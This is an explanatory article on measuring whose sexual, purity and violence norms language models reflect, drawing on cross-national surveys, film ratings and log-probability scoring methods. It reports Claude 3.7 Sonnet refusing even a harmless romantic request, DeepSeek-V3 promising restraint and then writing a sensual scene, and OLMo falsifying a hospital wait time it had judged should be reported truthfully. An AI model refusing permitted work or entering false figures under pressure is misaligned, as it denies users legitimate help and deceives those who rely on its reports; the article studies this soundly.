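# Whose sexual and purity norms have language models absorbed, and how can we measure it?

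## What does it mean for a language model to hold a sexual norm?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. It writes an answer by predicting one word after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them about sex, marriage and other matters they might once have discussed with a friend or a priest. Companies offer much the same model in most parts of the world, so one program advises people whose societies disagree about what is proper.

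Suppose a 24-year-old woman writes to ask for advice because her boyfriend wants her to move in with him before they marry. Few Swedes would see a moral question in it. In 2011 the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs, asked 1,206 people in Sweden whether sex before marriage can be justified. On a ten-point scale from "never" to "always", 71.4 per cent chose "always" and 3.6 per cent chose "never". In Indonesia, 78.2 per cent of the 3,200 people interviewed in 2018 chose "never" and 1.6 per cent chose "always" (World Values Survey, 2023). The Indonesian figures are raw counts of respondents, and the two surveys were seven years apart, but neither fact could plausibly explain a gap of about 70 points.

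In Indonesia the request also has a legal side. The country's new penal code, which took effect in January 2026, punishes cohabitation outside marriage with six months in prison and sex outside marriage with up to a year (Karmini, 2026, *Indonesia's new penal code takes effect, marking historic break with colonial law*). Adultery cases can go ahead only if a spouse, parent or child complains, so a disapproving father can start one.

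Any reply to the woman reflects a norm. Advice about the lease and the housework implies that living together is morally unremarkable, and most of the Swedes would agree. Advice that begins with her parents' feelings and her religious duties implies that living together raises moral questions. A model could first ask where she lives, but it would still have to choose what to tell someone in Jakarta.

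A sexual norm is a shared view of which sexual conduct, relationships or depictions are acceptable. People who hold one usually believe in it, and may feel shame or disgust when someone breaks it. Philosophers dispute whether a language model believes anything, but a study of its norms can leave that question open. Researchers can test whether a model's output follows a norm with some regularity across many questions and wordings. If the output is systematically closer to the views of some populations than to those of others, the model has a cultural skew.

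### Stated judgement, country estimate and conduct

The most direct test is to ask a model whether something is morally acceptable. Its answer is its *stated judgement*, and researchers usually collect such answers with questionnaires that psychologists or pollsters wrote for people. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the items of three established questionnaires one at a time, with the original answer options, ran each model five times and averaged the scores. Researchers can't mark these answers right or wrong. They can only pick a reference population, meaning a group of people who have answered the same question, and report how close the model comes to it.

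A *country estimate* is a model's prediction of what people in a named country would answer. Pollsters have asked those people, so the prediction has a right answer, give or take sampling error. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) turned survey questions on topics such as sex before marriage and homosexuality into prompts. It used the probabilities that models assigned to possible next words to calculate a justifiability score for each act, then compared the scores with the surveys.

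Sexual norms are hard to predict in this way. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports that sex before marriage and homosexuality are among the topics on which countries disagree most. The models in that study gave scores that were more approving on average than the survey answers and varied less between countries. The second fault is usually called compression, and it makes countries such as Sweden and Indonesia look more alike than they are. Compression is an error in a model's knowledge of what people in each country think. A model without this error could still state judgements of its own that are close to Swedish opinion.

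*Conduct* is what a model does with a request: comply, soften, warn or refuse. In *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, Lai (2025) sent the same twenty English role-play requests to four models in April and May 2025. The requests had four levels of explicitness, from watching a sunset together to graphic sex, and Lai scored each reply from 0 (flat refusal) to 4 (explicit or strongly implied sexual activity). Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all twenty, including the sunset request. GPT-4o wrote romance but steered away from anything stronger, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went further before it stopped. DeepSeek-V3 was erratic, and in some replies it promised to keep things respectful and then wrote the sensual scene. One mildly suggestive request scored 0 with Claude, 1 with GPT-4o and 4 with both of the others. Five requests per level is a small sample and developers have since replaced all four models, so the ranking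 is of historical interest. The spread between the models is more informative because they all received the same requests in the same language, so the differences must come from the systems or from chance variation in their replies.

The three measures can give different results for the same model. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports a 25-country survey in which 36 per cent of Swedes and 85 per cent of Indonesians called watching pornography morally unacceptable. Suppose a model says that watching pornography is a private matter for adults, guesses that the Indonesian figure is 60 per cent, and refuses to write an erotic scene between a husband and wife for a novelist. Its stated opinion is liberal, its knowledge of Indonesia is poor and its conduct is strict. There is little point in asking which of these is the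 model's real norm, because they affect different people. The opinion matters to users who want moral advice, the estimate to users who want to learn about Indonesia, and the conduct to the novelist.

Experiments have found gaps of this kind, though mostly on subjects other than sex. Jung and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in realistic tasks, such as writing reference letters or advising on a personal dilemma. The scores did not predict the behaviour, and for sexism and racism, models that gave less prejudiced answers on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in the task. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten models declared on a questionnaire with the values they acted on in everyday dilemmas, and found a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for human participants was only slightly higher,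 at 0.41, so people show a similar mismatch.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used a tighter design that compared each model's actions with its own judgements. In one of the 248 scenarios, a hospital will lose a bonus, and an administrator named Dana may lose her job, unless the average emergency wait is under thirty minutes. The true figure is thirty-eight. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When put in Dana's place, it entered twenty-nine in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, the model took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five.

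In the hospital case, OLMo did something it had judged wrong, whereas the model in the pornography example refuses to write about something it has judged to be a private matter. That refusal doesn't necessarily express condemnation. In Lai's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies followed nearly the same formula each time, including an offer to help with other creative writing. Lai interprets them as expressing a duty-based ethics, but they seem to be weak evidence for that, because a company worried about under-age users or bad press could have its model give the same replies.

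### Purity and harm

Suppose two unmarried adults have sex. Both want to, they use contraception, and nobody else finds out. Someone whose morality is based on *harm*, meaning injury or suffering to somebody, would find no victim. Many people would still condemn the couple. If asked why, they might say the couple had degraded something sacred or given in to appetite. This concern with sanctity, self-control and degradation is called *purity*, though some psychologists call it "sanctity".

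People can reach the same verdict out of concern for purity or for harm. One person may oppose pornography because it corrupts the viewer, and another because the industry exploits performers. So a model's disapproval of pornography is weak evidence by itself that the model holds a purity norm. To test for one, researchers have to ask the model for its reasons, or vary the amount of harm while keeping the sexual act the same.

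People who are relaxed about sex can still be strict about other moral questions. *Sweden, the extreme country*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, describes a Swedish public that has few problems with premarital sex or homosexuality but reacts strongly when a parent hits a child or a man hits his wife. It adds that the reverse is true in many countries.

The best-known account of such differences is Moral Foundations Theory, which the social psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with colleagues from 2004 onwards. According to the theory, people everywhere start with the same few moral sensitivities, and each culture builds its own virtues and rules on them. The original five are care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Later versions add liberty, or split fairness into equality and proportionality. The theory is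 about how people judge, not whether they judge well.

*Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) summarises cross-cultural findings from the theory's proponents. In a study of 25 populations, support for care, equality and proportionality was fairly even, while support for authority, loyalty and purity differed most. The idea of purity has been criticised, including in *Problem of Purity*, which argues that psychologists have never properly defined it. The term is still useful for talking about sex, as a label for one family of reasons that people give.

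Purity drew more support in populations that are not WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Psychologists have mostly studied WEIRD societies, and a researcher who has tested only American students may mistake their morality for everyone's. A model could inherit the same narrowness. But WEIRD societies do not share one sexual morality. In interviews conducted for Evans and colleagues, 39 per cent of Americans and 5 per cent of Swedes said that homosexuality is morally wrong. A finding that a model leans "Western" on sex therefore does not show which Western society's norms it is closest to.

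### Where a norm can enter a model

A language model starts absorbing sexual norms during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it practises predicting the next word in an enormous collection of writing. If unmarried couples in that writing share flats and nobody remarks on it, the model will tend to continue a story about such a couple without remarking on it either, even if nobody intended this. Reblitz-Richardson reports from earlier work on a handful of open models that their broad grasp of moral matters forms during pretraining, and that the habit of refusing comes later, as a thin layer that responds to a narrow range of harmful content. If larger models develop in the same way, one could absorb a great deal about purity from its training text and still refuse requests for quite different reasons.

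After pretraining, developers hire people to label text and rank the model's answers. A rater might compare two replies to the same question, one congratulating the woman on her new home and one urging her to wait for the wedding, and mark the better one. Thousands of these choices make up the *preference data*, and further training moves the model towards the kind of reply raters preferred. It matters who is in this *annotator pool*, because raters can hardly avoid drawing on their own norms on questions about sex, whatever their instructions.

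Training after pretraining can change a model's behaviour considerably. Reblitz-Richardson compared two models built on the same pretrained base, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2. Meta's model acted against its own moral judgement under pressure, while the test detected no such gap between judgement and action in Tulu 3. Human rankings are only one part of this later training, so the comparison does not isolate the raters' influence.

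A norm can also come from the *content policy*, the company's written rules on what its models may produce. Developers apply these rules when they train a model and when they write the standing instructions that it receives with every conversation. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025 OpenAI relaxed its rules on sexual and violent content and allowed written erotica in appropriate contexts, as part of a move away from what it called "AI paternalism". This change came from a few people at one company revising a document, not from a shift in any population's views on erotica. Such rules can also have motives other than moral ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in an edition the company has since revised, lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its rules.

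OpenAI's February rules sorted content into tiers, as the blogger Zvi describes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Erotica and gore belonged to a "sensitive" tier, which the model could produce in some circumstances. The strictest tier contained only sexual content involving minors, which the model could not produce even by reworking text a user had supplied. The law and all the major developers ban such content. Anthropic prohibits any material that describes or encourages the sexual exploitation of children, and its *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) records that in April 2024 it signed a set of design principles from Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse. We can't infer cultural skew from a refusal in this area, so the comparison between populations concerns adult sexuality, where they do differ.

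The last entry point is a *moderation filter*, a classifier separate from the model that reads what the user types or what the model writes and blocks or flags whatever it scores as unacceptable. Companies often use one in addition to training the model. OpenAI, for instance, removes child abuse material from its training data and trains its models not to produce it, and also works to detect, block and report users' attempts to obtain it. With erotica, a filter can stop a scene that the model would otherwise have written. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer may never encounter the filter used in the company's app, so two people can see different behavior from the same model. Users usually can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or a filter. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Lai's most graphic requests with one stock sentence about helpful and harmless content, which could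 have come from either its training or a filter.

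## How do attitudes to sex and violence differ between populations?

Researchers need to know what different populations think before they can say that a model leans towards one population's sexual norms. The best recent figures come from Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation that surveyed more than 30,000 people in 25 countries between January and May 2025. Evans and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Respondents classed each of nine behaviours as "morally unacceptable", "morally acceptable" or "not a moral issue". The table leaves out drinking, gambling and marijuana use, and shows the percentage who answered "morally unacceptable" for the other six behaviours in eight countries chosen for contrast.

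| Country | Homosexuality | Abortion | Pornography | Divorce | Contraceptives | Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5 | 5 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 77 |
| France | 12 | 11 | 43 | 6 | 2 | 53 |
| Japan | 21 | 18 | 20 | 7 | 6 | 65 |
| Brazil | 28 | 73 | 68 | 21 | 18 | 77 |
| United States | 39 | 47 | 52 | 23 | 8 | 90 |
| Turkey | 80 | 51 | 69 | 17 | 18 | 92 |
| Indonesia | 93 | 93 | 85 | 45 | 28 | 92 |
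| Nigeria | 96 | 86 | 85 | 55 | 47 | 83 |
| Lowest and highest of the 25 | 5–96 | 5–93 | 20–85 | 4–65 | 1–48 | 53–92 |

On homosexuality, Sweden and Nigeria are 91 points apart, which is close to the largest gap a survey could find. Opinion on affairs is much more uniform. A majority condemns them in every country, and the French are the most relaxed about them at 53 per cent. (The pornography range covers 24 countries, because the pollsters did not ask about it in India.)

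Countries also rank differently from one question to the next. Brazilians disapprove of abortion far more than homosexuality, while Turks disapprove of homosexuality more than abortion. In Kenya, 80 per cent condemn homosexuality but only 70 per cent condemn affairs, a smaller share than in Sweden. Swedes object to pornography more often than the Japanese do. A finding that a model is closest to Sweden is therefore incomplete unless the researcher specifies which questions it is based on.

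### Differences within countries

Men and women differ in their attitudes to sex, but neither group is consistently stricter. Evans and colleagues found that women were more likely than men to condemn pornography in nearly every country. The gap is 22 percentage points in Spain and South Korea, where most women call pornography unacceptable and most men do not. In the United States, 58 per cent of women and 47 per cent of men call it unacceptable. Men are often stricter about homosexuality. In Greece, 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women call it unacceptable, as do 20 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women in Britain.

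Older adults tend to disapprove more of pornography and homosexuality, but younger adults disapprove somewhat more of affairs. In Canada, 85 per cent of people under 40 condemn affairs, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 40 and over. Less educated adults are stricter on nearly all nine behaviours. In the report's largest example, 70 per cent of Mexicans without a secondary education condemn marijuana, compared with 39 per cent of those with one.

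Attitudes also differ by religion within a country. In the United States, 59 per cent of Protestants and 34 per cent of Catholics say homosexuality is wrong. The Protestant figure is the same as India's national result and the Catholic figure is the same as Hungary's, so an "American" reference population averages groups that differ on this question as much as those two countries do.

People of the same religion can also hold very different views in different countries. Seven per cent of Christians in Sweden consider abortion wrong, compared with 40 per cent in Spain and a majority in the United States, Latin America and Africa. Among Muslims, the share is 93 per cent in Indonesia and about a third in Israel. Most Brazilians and South Africans with no religion call abortion wrong, so they are stricter on average than Swedish Christians. On this question, country seems to matter at least as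 much as religion. A prompt asking a model to answer "as a Christian" would therefore also need to specify a country.

### Attitudes are moving

Pew also asked about most of these behaviours in 2013, in 22 of the same countries. Disapproval of divorce has since fallen in half of them. It fell most in Kenya, from 59 per cent in 2013 to 30 per cent in 2025. It fell by about ten points in both Indonesia and Mexico, and from 61 to 55 per cent in Nigeria. In India it rose from 53 to 65 per cent, largely because Indian women became stricter. Several countries also became less disapproving of homosexuality and abortion. Attitudes to affairs and contraception did not shift in a common direction.

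Comparing 2013 with 2025 can miss a rise and fall in between, and attitudes to gay people show signs of one. *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (Jones, 2026) reports that 62 per cent of Americans called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable in 2026, the lowest figure in Gallup's long-running poll since 2016. Support for legal same-sex marriage was 65 per cent, six points below its peak in 2022 and 2023. PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) also reports a dip since 2022, although most Americans still support same-sex marriage and laws against discrimination.

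Acceptance of LGBTQ+ people has also fallen outside the United States. *Survey Finds Global Decline in Acceptance of LGBTQ+ People* (Ellerton, 2026) describes an Ipsos poll of 19,019 people in 26 countries, conducted in April and May 2026. Forty-nine per cent said that queer people should be open about their orientation or gender identity, six points fewer than in 2021. Support for marriage or some other legal recognition of same-sex couples fell by eight points to 66 per cent. Ipsos considers its samples representative of the whole population in only 16 of the 26 countries. Its questions were also about openness and law rather than morality. A person can think homosexuality wrong and still favour legal recognition, so we can't simply treat these figures as a continuation of the moral surveys.

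Because these attitudes change over time, comparing them with a language model's is difficult. A model learns from text written over many years, but researchers may compare it with a survey from a single year. If they find the model more liberal than Indians on divorce, some of the gap may be due to changes in Indian attitudes.

### Violence on a ten-point scale

Pew's list contains no acts of violence. To study those, most researchers use the World Values Survey, in which people rate acts from 1 ("never" justifiable) to 10 ("always"). The sexual items include homosexuality, sex before marriage, casual sex and prostitution. The violence items include a man beating his wife, parents beating their children, violence against other people and political violence. Because the same people rate both sets on the same scale, researchers can compare how much countries disagree about sex and about violence.

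Populations disagree far more about sex than about violence. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* used the survey's seventh wave, with interviews from 2017 onwards in 55 countries. It averaged the answers in each country, converted the averages to a scale from −1 to 1, and calculated the variance, which is the average squared distance of the countries from the overall mean. *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (Meijer, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024), an earlier paper on the same data, adds a figure for casual sex. The last column below gives the square root of each variance, converted back into points on the original scale.

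| Act | Variance between countries | Typical distance from the mean (points out of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex before marriage | 0.219 | 2.1 |
| Homosexuality | 0.209 | 2.1 |
| Casual sex | 0.122 | 1.6 |
| A man beating his wife | 0.018 | 0.6 |
| Violence against other people | 0.015 | 0.6 |

The variance between countries in attitudes to premarital sex is about twelve times that for wife-beating. In the units of the last column, countries are three to four times as far apart on premarital sex as on wife-beating. Of the survey's 19 acts, countries disagree most about premarital sex and homosexuality, and violence against others and wife-beating are among the three they disagree about least. The variances for beating children and for political violence must lie between 0.018 and 0.126, the third lowest and third highest values on the list.

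Small differences between national averages at the bottom of the scale can still matter. If 15 per cent of people in a country chose 5 for wife-beating and everyone else chose 1, the average would be 1.6, only 0.6 higher than in a country where everyone chose 1. But a woman who marries in the first country is much more likely to have a husband who thinks it is sometimes acceptable to hit her.

People also agree more strongly about some kinds of violence than others. VoxDash's *Justifiable*, a tabulation dated 2015, pools the answers of 86,272 people worldwide on whether it is justifiable for parents to beat children. Just over half said it was never justifiable. About 17 per cent chose 6 or higher, and 3 per cent said "always". The 49 per cent who did not say "never" include many who chose 2 or 3 and would probably tell a friend that they oppose it. A headline writer could truthfully report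 that either 17 or 49 per cent of people "justify" beating children, depending on which answers the writer counted.

The variances also have a technical flaw. Meijer and colleagues replaced every missing answer with 0 before averaging, on a scale whose lowest answer is 1. This lowers the averages, although they argue that it keeps non-response from influencing them. If a fifth of a country's respondents skip a question, the country's score drops from 5 to 4 when the rest average 5, but only from 1 to 0.8 when the rest average 1. The error can therefore shift the sexual items, which have higher averages, much more than the violence items. It could exaggerate the contrast in the table, though it seems unlikely to produce a twelvefold difference. Pew's data, which didn't go through this step, also show an enormous spread on homosexuality.

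#### Strict about sex, strict about violence?

A society that is strict about sex is not necessarily strict about violence. In *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality*, Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson (2024) analysed answers to 18 of the "justifiable" items, using survey data from 63 countries. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, and found two main groups. One group contained homosexuality, casual sex, premarital sex, prostitution, abortion and divorce, along with euthanasia and suicide. The other contained wife-beating, violence and political violence, along with theft, bribery and cheating on taxes.

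Strimling and colleagues then calculated each country's average score for each group. The correlation between the two averages was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from no relation. Whether a country condemns premarital sex is therefore almost no help in predicting how readily its people excuse a beating. Strimling and colleagues took the distinction between the two groups from 2011 work by Vauclair and Fischer, who found that a country's emphasis on personal autonomy predicted its views on sexual matters but not on dishonest or illegal acts.

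Beating children fits the scheme poorly because it goes mostly with the violent and dishonest acts but also has a modest negative link with the sexual group. Countries that are more permissive about sex tend to be less permissive about hitting children, which agrees with the Swedish pattern that the Institute for Futures Studies describes. The death penalty belongs to neither group.

Wife-beating and fare-dodging end up in the same group, perhaps partly because of how people use the answer scale. In some countries people may avoid the ends of any scale, which would raise the averages for all the acts that others firmly mark "never". The two groups are still useful to anyone testing a model, who would need to score sex and violence separately.

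Another possible explanation is that countries agree more about acts that wrong somebody. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* reports that in Pew's 2013 data, sex between unmarried adults had a variance of 0.268 and affairs had a variance of 0.021. Both are sex outside marriage, but an affair usually betrays someone. This fits the distinction between purity and harm, since countries would agree about acts with an obvious victim and disagree about acts that are wrong only if purity matters. The disagreement about abortion could fit too, because people disagree about whether abortion has a victim. The disagreement about beating children is harder to explain this way, because beating a child clearly hurts another person.

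#### When newer data will arrive

The seventh wave of the World Values Survey is getting old. It received its final update in April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* notice. Combined with the European Values Study, it covers more than 156,000 people interviewed between 2017 and 2022 in 92 countries and regions. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and was planned to run until 2026. South Africa has finished its interviews and handed over the data, according to *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, but in spring 2026 the World Values Survey still listed the seventh wave as its newest documentation. A new European survey is also under way, with interviews in several countries in October 2026 and more countries to follow in 2027, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* (2025) page.

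Studies of language models have therefore had to use answers that are at least three or four years old, and often older. The next wave will face a further difficulty in Indonesia, where interviewers will ask about premarital sex, which the country recently made a crime.

### When people think a husband may hit his wife

The Demographic and Health Surveys ask nationally representative samples of men and women whether a husband is justified in beating his wife in particular situations, rather than asking about wife-beating in general. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, lists these situations, which include burning a meal, arguing with him, neglecting the children, going out without telling him and refusing to have sex. The institute's charts count everyone who accepts at least one of these reasons.

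Asking about specific reasons for beating a wife will normally find more acceptance than a single question about beating in general. Someone who would choose "never" on the ten-point scale may hesitate when asked about a wife who neglects her children. Both answers reflect the person's opinion. The general answer is the principle they would state, while the specific one is probably closer to how they would react if a neighbour beat his wife. The World Bank publishes separate series for several of the reasons, so a researcher can check whether women in a given country respond differently to burnt food and neglected children.

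The question about refusing sex concerns attitudes to both sex and violence. A man who thinks a husband may beat his wife for saying no accepts the violence and also believes that a wife owes her husband sex. This sexual norm has little to do with purity, and a test with questions only about homosexuality and premarital sex would not measure it.

Women as well as men often accept wife-beating. MPR News' *Alarming number of women think spousal abuse is sometimes OK* (2015) quotes Rachel Tulchin, then a policy adviser at the Clinton Foundation, who had worked on a report that used the ten-point survey. She describes communities where a wife is expected to ask permission before leaving the house and never argue back, and where both women and men see it as normal for a husband to hit his wife for breaking these rules. Serrano Montilla (2020) studied the answers of 81,516 people in 54 countries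 to questions about wife-beating because men's and women's attitudes may affect how common the abuse is. The study looked for causes of these attitudes in individuals' values and in the inequality of their societies.

### How far to trust the answers

People tend to give interviewers the answer that sounds respectable, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. What sounds respectable depends on the country. A Nigerian who privately sees nothing wrong with homosexuality has good reason not to say so, and a Swede who disapproves of it may prefer to sound tolerant. If both happen often, surveys overstate the difference between the two countries' attitudes. Surveys probably understate acceptance of wife-beating, because people who have heard a public campaign against it know they are expected to disapprove.

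The method of interviewing could make this worse. Evans and colleagues report that interviewers met people face to face in ten countries, including Nigeria, Indonesia, Kenya and Turkey, the four most disapproving of homosexuality. They phoned people in Sweden, Japan and eleven other countries. Australians and nearly all the Americans answered on a screen, without an interviewer. Differences in method therefore overlap with differences in culture, and we can't separate their effects using the published percentages. Still, politeness to interviewers is very unlikely to explain the whole 91-point gap.

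Online surveys have a different weakness. Counting refusals at every stage, from joining the panel to answering the main questionnaire, the response rate among Americans was only about 3 per cent. The pollsters weight the answers to match the population on age, education, religion and other traits, but weighting can't correct for differences they haven't measured, such as a greater willingness among respondents to discuss pornography with strangers.

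Question wording also matters. Americans were offered the answer "morally wrong", while everyone else was offered "morally unacceptable". "Wrong" sounds a little blunter, and some people who would call pornography unacceptable may hesitate to call it wrong. Respondents could also answer "not a moral issue". Swedes who give that answer about contraceptives are counted as not disapproving, along with those who answer "morally acceptable", though the first group may find the question itself odd.

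Respondents use the ten-point scale to rate whether an act can be "justified". That wording suits violence better than consensual sex, because people justify things that need an excuse. Someone who thinks homosexuality needs no excuse has to choose 10, "always justifiable", even though their view is closer to "there is nothing to justify". The same problem arises when researchers give the questionnaire to a model, since a number alone can't convey the difference.

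Translation adds more uncertainty. The survey teams translate the questionnaire into each country's main languages, and "beating" has no fixed equivalent in them. If the word used in one country covers a slap on the hand and the word used in another implies bruises, respondents in the two countries have answered different questions about their children. This might be one reason so many people choose something other than "never". Sexual terms have the same problem. "Casual sex" could suggest a one-night stand in one place and any sex without an engagement in another.

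### What film classifiers object to

Surveys about behaviour leave out attitudes to depictions of that behaviour, which matter a great deal for a model's conduct, such as when it declines to write a love scene. A person may condemn murder but enjoy crime novels, or approve of premarital sex but not want it shown on television at six o'clock.

Film ratings offer some evidence on attitudes to depictions of sex and violence, because boards in many countries rate the same films. Price, Palsson and Gentile used two American review services' measurements of the sex, violence and profanity in more than 1,000 films to examine how much weight each country gave to each when assigning a mature rating. The United States and the Asian countries gave the most weight to sex. The Scandinavian countries gave sex the least weight and violence the most. Among English-speaking countries, the United States gave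 the least weight to violence and the most to profanity. Price and colleagues call the American approach puzzling, because the evidence of harm to children is strongest for violence.

A larger but cruder comparison found similar results for Scandinavia. In *Which countries care most about sex in movies?*, Follows collected ratings from 44 countries for 5,918 films released between 2000 and 2023. For each country, he calculated the correlation between the severity of a film's rating and the amount of sex in it. A value of 1 would mean that ratings rise perfectly in step with sexual content, and 0 would mean that there is no link. He later did the same for violence.

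| Country | Correlation of rating with sex | Correlation of rating with violence |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Denmark | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Norway | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| United Kingdom | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Canada | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Singapore | 0.56 | 0.37 |

Japan's ratings had the highest correlation with sexual content, at 0.59. The United States, at 0.44, was level with Britain and below Canada and Ireland, so American classifiers do not stand out on this measure. Price and colleagues, however, placed the United States among the countries that give sex the most weight. The two studies measure somewhat different things. A correlation shows how consistently ratings follow one kind of content, not how severe they are. It also doesn't account for other content in the film. If violent films tend to contain little sex, a board that is strict about violence will show a lower correlation with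 sex. Follows also built his measures of content partly from the American and British boards' descriptions, which might raise the figures for those two countries.

Follows suggests that the high scores in East Asia may reflect conservative values about sex in the media. But only 20 per cent of Japanese respondents in Pew's survey called viewing pornography morally unacceptable, the lowest share of any public surveyed. In Sweden, where the film board gives sex almost no weight in its ratings, the share was 36 per cent. Film ratings exist mainly to protect children, so a country can consistently think that adults may watch what they like and still keep sex away from the young. This means we can't predict a country's rules on depictions from its moral opinions. A model that refuses to write erotica might look strict compared with Japanese opinion on pornography but ordinary compared with the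 Japanese film board.

### Are Americans strict about sex and lenient about violence?

People often make this complaint about American culture, and since American companies build many of the leading models, people could easily use it to explain how the models behave. The claim about sex is true when Americans are compared with Europeans. Americans are more disapproving of homosexuality, abortion, divorce and affairs than the public in any of the ten European countries that Pew Research Center surveyed, though their views on pornography and contraception are within the European range. Among all 25 countries surveyed, Americans are mostly in the middle, though only Indonesians and Turks condemn affairs more often. Americans are more disapproving of homosexuality than Brazilians, Mexicans or Argentines, but less disapproving of abortion.

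The evidence that Americans are morally lenient about violence is much weaker. National averages on wife-beating and on violence against others are so close that few countries can be far more lenient than the rest, and the United States does not stand out in the published comparisons. American support for the death penalty, which often comes up in this argument, is a poor guide to what Americans think about people hitting each other, because opinion on executions belonged to neither of the groups that Strimling and colleagues found.

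American film classifiers give violence less weight than their counterparts in other English-speaking countries, and they may be following their audience. According to the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings*, the ratings board aims to reflect what parents think about sex, violence, language and drugs. The Geena Davis Institute's *Movie Ratings* (2015) reports that sex and nudity were American parents' greatest concern, with violence towards the lower end. A parent can worry more about a sex scene than a gunfight without thinking that sex is worse than shooting someone, perhaps because she expects her twelve-year-old to know already that shooting people is wrong.

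## How can a model's answers be matched to a population?

To find out whose sexual norms a model's answers most resemble, researchers have to choose survey questions, put them to the model, turn its output into numbers, choose which survey respondents to compare it with, and calculate how far its numbers are from theirs. Every step involves a decision that can change the result, and researchers have made different ones.

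### Choosing the questions

Most researchers borrow questions from existing surveys because the human answers are already available. GlobalOpinionQA, a widely used collection introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), combines 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey. Most of these questions concern politics or particular countries and regions, so a model's average score across the collection is a poor measure of its sexual norms.

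A drawback of famous surveys is that models' training text probably includes both the questions and the published results. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used the European Social Survey partly for this reason.

The researcher also has to give each answer a number. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* scored Pew's "morally acceptable" as +1, "morally unacceptable" as −1, and "not a moral issue" as 0. Under this coding, a country where everybody thinks contraception is not a moral issue gets the same score as one where half the people think it is morally acceptable and half think it is unacceptable.

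### The log-probability score

The oldest of the methods described here does not ask the model for an opinion at all. The researcher writes the start of a sentence, such as "In Indonesia, sex before marriage is", and looks up the probabilities that the model assigns to an approving and a disapproving ending. Suppose it gives "right" a probability of 2 per cent and "wrong" 8 per cent. The score is log 0.02 − log 0.08, or about −1.4, and a negative score means that the disapproving ending is more likely. A single pair of words could mislead, so researchers average over several pairs:

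score = (1/K) × Σ [log P(approving ending) − log P(disapproving ending)]

Here K is the number of pairs and Σ means "add up over all of them".

The method comes from Ramezani and Xu's *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023). They used five pairs of opposing phrases, including "right" and "wrong", "morally good" and "morally bad", and "always justifiable" and "never justifiable". They tested three sizes of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, all early OpenAI models trained mostly on English. They compared the results with average answers from the World Values Survey (19 topics in 55 countries) and Pew's 2013 survey (eight topics in 40 countries).

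Their formula counts only the probability of the last token, which can be a word or part of one. "Always justifiable" and "never justifiable" end in the same token, so the score for that pair depends on how predictable "justifiable" is after "always" and after "never", not on which phrase the model is more likely to write. In a later study, *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) added up the log-probabilities across endings of more than one token.

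GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the World Values Survey and 0.50 with Pew, compared with 0.21 and 0.47 for the largest GPT-2 model. When Ramezani and Xu gave GPT-3 the same topics as multiple-choice questions, its correlation with the World Values Survey fell to 0.35, but its correlation with Pew rose to 0.66. Using a different sentence template lowered the World Values Survey correlation from 0.41 to 0.08.

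A prompt that names a country measures the model's estimate of that country's views. The same prompt without the country's name comes closer to measuring the model's own stated judgement. Ramezani and Xu also tested GPT-3 this way, and its scores correlated at 0.85 with English-speaking online workers' moral ratings of a separate list of actions. That list was easier because it included actions such as killing people, on which most of the world agrees. The correlation with the World Values Survey was 0.35, and adding the names of 55 countries raised it by only 0.06.

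The models' estimates were more accurate for rich Western countries than for the rest. GPT-3 overestimated how acceptable people outside the rich West find casual sex, and underestimated how acceptable people in the rich West find homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage. These errors make the two groups of countries look more alike than they are, a compression that later studies also found. GPT-3 was also poor at identifying the topics that divide countries. Its scores implied that theft is more controversial than abortion.

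#### What training on surveys gained and cost

Ramezani and Xu then tried to correct the smallest GPT-2 model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new text. They turned individual survey answers into sentences of the form "A person in [country] believes [topic] is [rating]", and kept some of the data out of training to test the model. The table gives the correlations before and after fine-tuning.

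| Kept out of training | World Values Survey | Pew | English speakers' ratings (0.80 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of country–topic pairs | 0.27 → 0.83 | 0.20 → 0.82 | 0.71 or 0.64 |
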